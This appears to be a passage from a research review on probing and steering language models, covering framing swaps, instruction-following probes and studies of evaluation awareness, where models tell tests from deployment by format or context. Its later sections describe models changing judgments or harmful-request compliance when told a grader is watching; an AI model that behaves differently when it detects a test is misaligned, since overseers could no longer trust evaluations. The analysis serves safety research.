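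*StateSwap* studies a change of framing by prompting Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM-4-9B to reason step by step and then pick out either the "Correct" or the "Wrong" options of a multiple-choice question. On MMLU questions, Qwen's accuracy was almost the same under the two framings (65.5% and 65.4%), but of the questions it got right under at least one framing, it got only 75.5% right under both. It therefore answered about 18% of all the questions correctly under only one framing. Some of this may be ordinary sensitivity to wording, which a comparison between two paraphrases of the same framing would reveal.

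The researchers added an untrained token to the end of each prompt and recorded its hidden state. In Qwen, the states for the "Correct" and "Wrong" framings were mixed at layer 1, clearly separate at layer 11 and less separate at layer 27. The researchers had also considered comparing Chinese with English instructions, but a classifier could distinguish those at early through late layers, plausibly because so much of the vocabulary and syntax differs. The "Correct" and "Wrong" prompts avoid most of that difference. But attention could copy the one word that distinguishes the prompts to the final token, so the separation alone doesn't show that the two framings lead to different reasoning.

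### What swapping and steering test

Activation swapping tests whether such a difference affects the output. A researcher replaces a hidden state, or part of one, as Dasgupta and colleagues did, with its counterpart from another prompt and lets the model continue. If the output changes, some difference between the two states must affect it. Steering instead adds a chosen direction to the hidden state.

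*StateSwap* exchanged the final token's states between the two framings of each question, in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen and layers 21 to 40 of GLM. The swap corrected more answers than it made wrong, raising accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points across the eight combinations of model, benchmark and framing. The overlap between the questions answered correctly under each framing rose by 1.2 to 5.3 points.

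These effects are modest, but several controls suggest that they depend on the content of the swapped state. Adding the extra token without swapping its state barely changed accuracy, and swapping the states of the last ordinary token had little effect on the responses. Replacing the extra token's state with zeros or random numbers disrupted the responses much more than the swap did.

The controls don't show that the gain in accuracy comes from the framing. Both states come from the same question, so the inserted one may carry a second attempt at the answer. On a Chinese medical benchmark, a vote over Qwen's ordinary answers from both framings reached 80.2% accuracy, almost the same as the 80.3% that the "Correct" prompts reached with states from the "Wrong" prompts. Voting over swapped runs from both framings reached 81.6%, so the swap may add something beyond an ordinary vote. A more specific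 control would insert a state from a paraphrase with the same framing. If that improved accuracy as much, the gain would not depend on the contrast between "Correct" and "Wrong".

If adding a direction to a hidden state changes the output, that does not establish which concept the direction represents. Suppose the toy model's answer depends only on the content number. An eight written as an equation has the hidden state (−1, −3). Adding the confounded direction (2, 6) gives (1, 3), which changes the answer from eight to seven. The template makes up 90% of the direction's squared length but contributes nothing to this change. A researcher who called this the "question direction" would wrongly conclude that phrasing a sum as a question changes the answer.

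The choice of outcome measure also matters. Swapping states between "3+4=" and "3+4 is" might replace "7" with "seven", which would greatly change the next-token probabilities but not the answer. Dasgupta and colleagues measured next-token probabilities, so the effects of their interventions could reflect a change in the answer or only in its wording. A researcher interested in arithmetic should count both forms as correct and report changes in the number separately from changes in how the model writes it.

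It is also ambiguous when an intervention has no effect. After a swap at one token, the model can still use the original instruction from earlier tokens. The intervention may also target the wrong layer, or the experiment may be too small, as in Sahoo and colleagues' steering test.

### Phrasing and instruction-following

In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will follow an instruction. They paired five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain words, with the same 100 tasks. They trained linear probes on the hidden state from before the model began its response. Across four models, probes at an early layer had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks, but were close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.56, on new types of instruction.

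Steering along the probe's direction raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, while steering along random directions lowered it by 2 to 8. To interpret the direction, Heo and colleagues altered 20 prompts by rephrasing them, substituting a more familiar task or making the instruction easier. In two Llama-2 models, the shift caused by rephrasing aligned most closely with the direction. They conclude that the direction has more to do with phrasing than with difficulty, and that phrasing is crucial to whether models comply.

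This is suggestive, but the alignment test does not show that the rephrasings that moved the hidden state also changed whether the model complied. GPT-4 wrote the rephrasings and checked their meaning, but the printed example changes "include keywords such as" to "including four words", which is a stricter request. All 20 prompts also came from one type of instruction.

The direction may partly represent the type of instruction. If Heo and colleagues trained each probe on all five types together, as their description suggests, the probe could succeed by learning which types the model usually follows. For example, if two types are equally common and the model follows one 90% of the time and the other 30%, a probe that recognises only the type has an AUROC of 0.81. Such a probe would work on new tasks but fail on new types, which is the pattern they found. Phi-3, the model with the highest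 AUROC, followed one type every time. Testing the probes separately within each type would remove this advantage. Heo and colleagues say that what the direction means is still an open question.

### When the format reveals the test

Whether format is a confound in studies of evaluation awareness depends on the question. It was a confound for Devbunova's standard probe, but it may also be how a model recognises a test.

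In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well open models' own judgments separated evaluation from deployment on Devbunova's four groups of prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of 0.676 and 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but about 0.5 on Devbunova's prompts. In benchmark format, these two models correctly identified over 90% of the evaluation prompts but almost none of the deployment prompts.

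These two models therefore seem to use format when they classify prompts as tests or non-tests. This may be reasonable, since a chatbot request rewritten as a multiple-choice question does look like a test. The labels record where each prompt came from, which may be impossible to tell from its text.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with up to 14 billion parameters to explain judgments about whether a prompt was an evaluation. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, format and artificial-looking details accounted for over 90% of the stated reasons. In the largest models, the share was about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved remembered benchmarks or inferences about the prompt's purpose. A separate analysis of how input tokens influenced the judgment showed a similar shift. The most influential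 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of total influence in the smaller Phi-3 model and 45% in the larger one.

Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the models' stated reasons may not reflect how the models reached their judgments, so the interventions in the study are more direct evidence. They used 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as evaluation. Rewriting the prompts to remove test-like features changed the judgment in 39% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Steering against an evaluation direction changed it in 16% to 41% of cases, and doing both changed it in 63% to 78%. Comparisons with neutral rewrites and random steering directions would show how many of these changes could result from any disturbance.

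Researchers who regard format as a confound want a probe that detects tests even when they resemble ordinary use. A probe that detected only format would miss those tests and would flag a student's multiple-choice homework. Others can reply that a model has only the prompt to go on, so it can recognise a test only through cues like format. Removing every cue would then also remove the recognition, so a probe's failure afterwards would not show that the model had never recognised tests.

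An experiment could separate these possibilities by independently varying format, explicit mentions of a test and familiar benchmark content. If one direction responds to all three cues, and steering along it changes whether the model classifies a prompt as a test whichever cue is present, format is probably one input to a more general representation of being tested. If the direction responds only to format, it is a format detector, even if the model uses it to classify prompts as tests.

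Nayan and colleagues report some evidence for a signal beyond the cues that drive the models' judgments. Their probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts for which the models' own judgments fell below chance. Steering also affected three other tasks, while steering along random directions did not. The probes must have detected something that remained after the rewriting, but it could be another surface cue.

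In their experiment with harmful requests, the average compliance rate across 35 models was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Without the last condition, researchers could easily have misattributed the drop to 13.2% to evaluation awareness.
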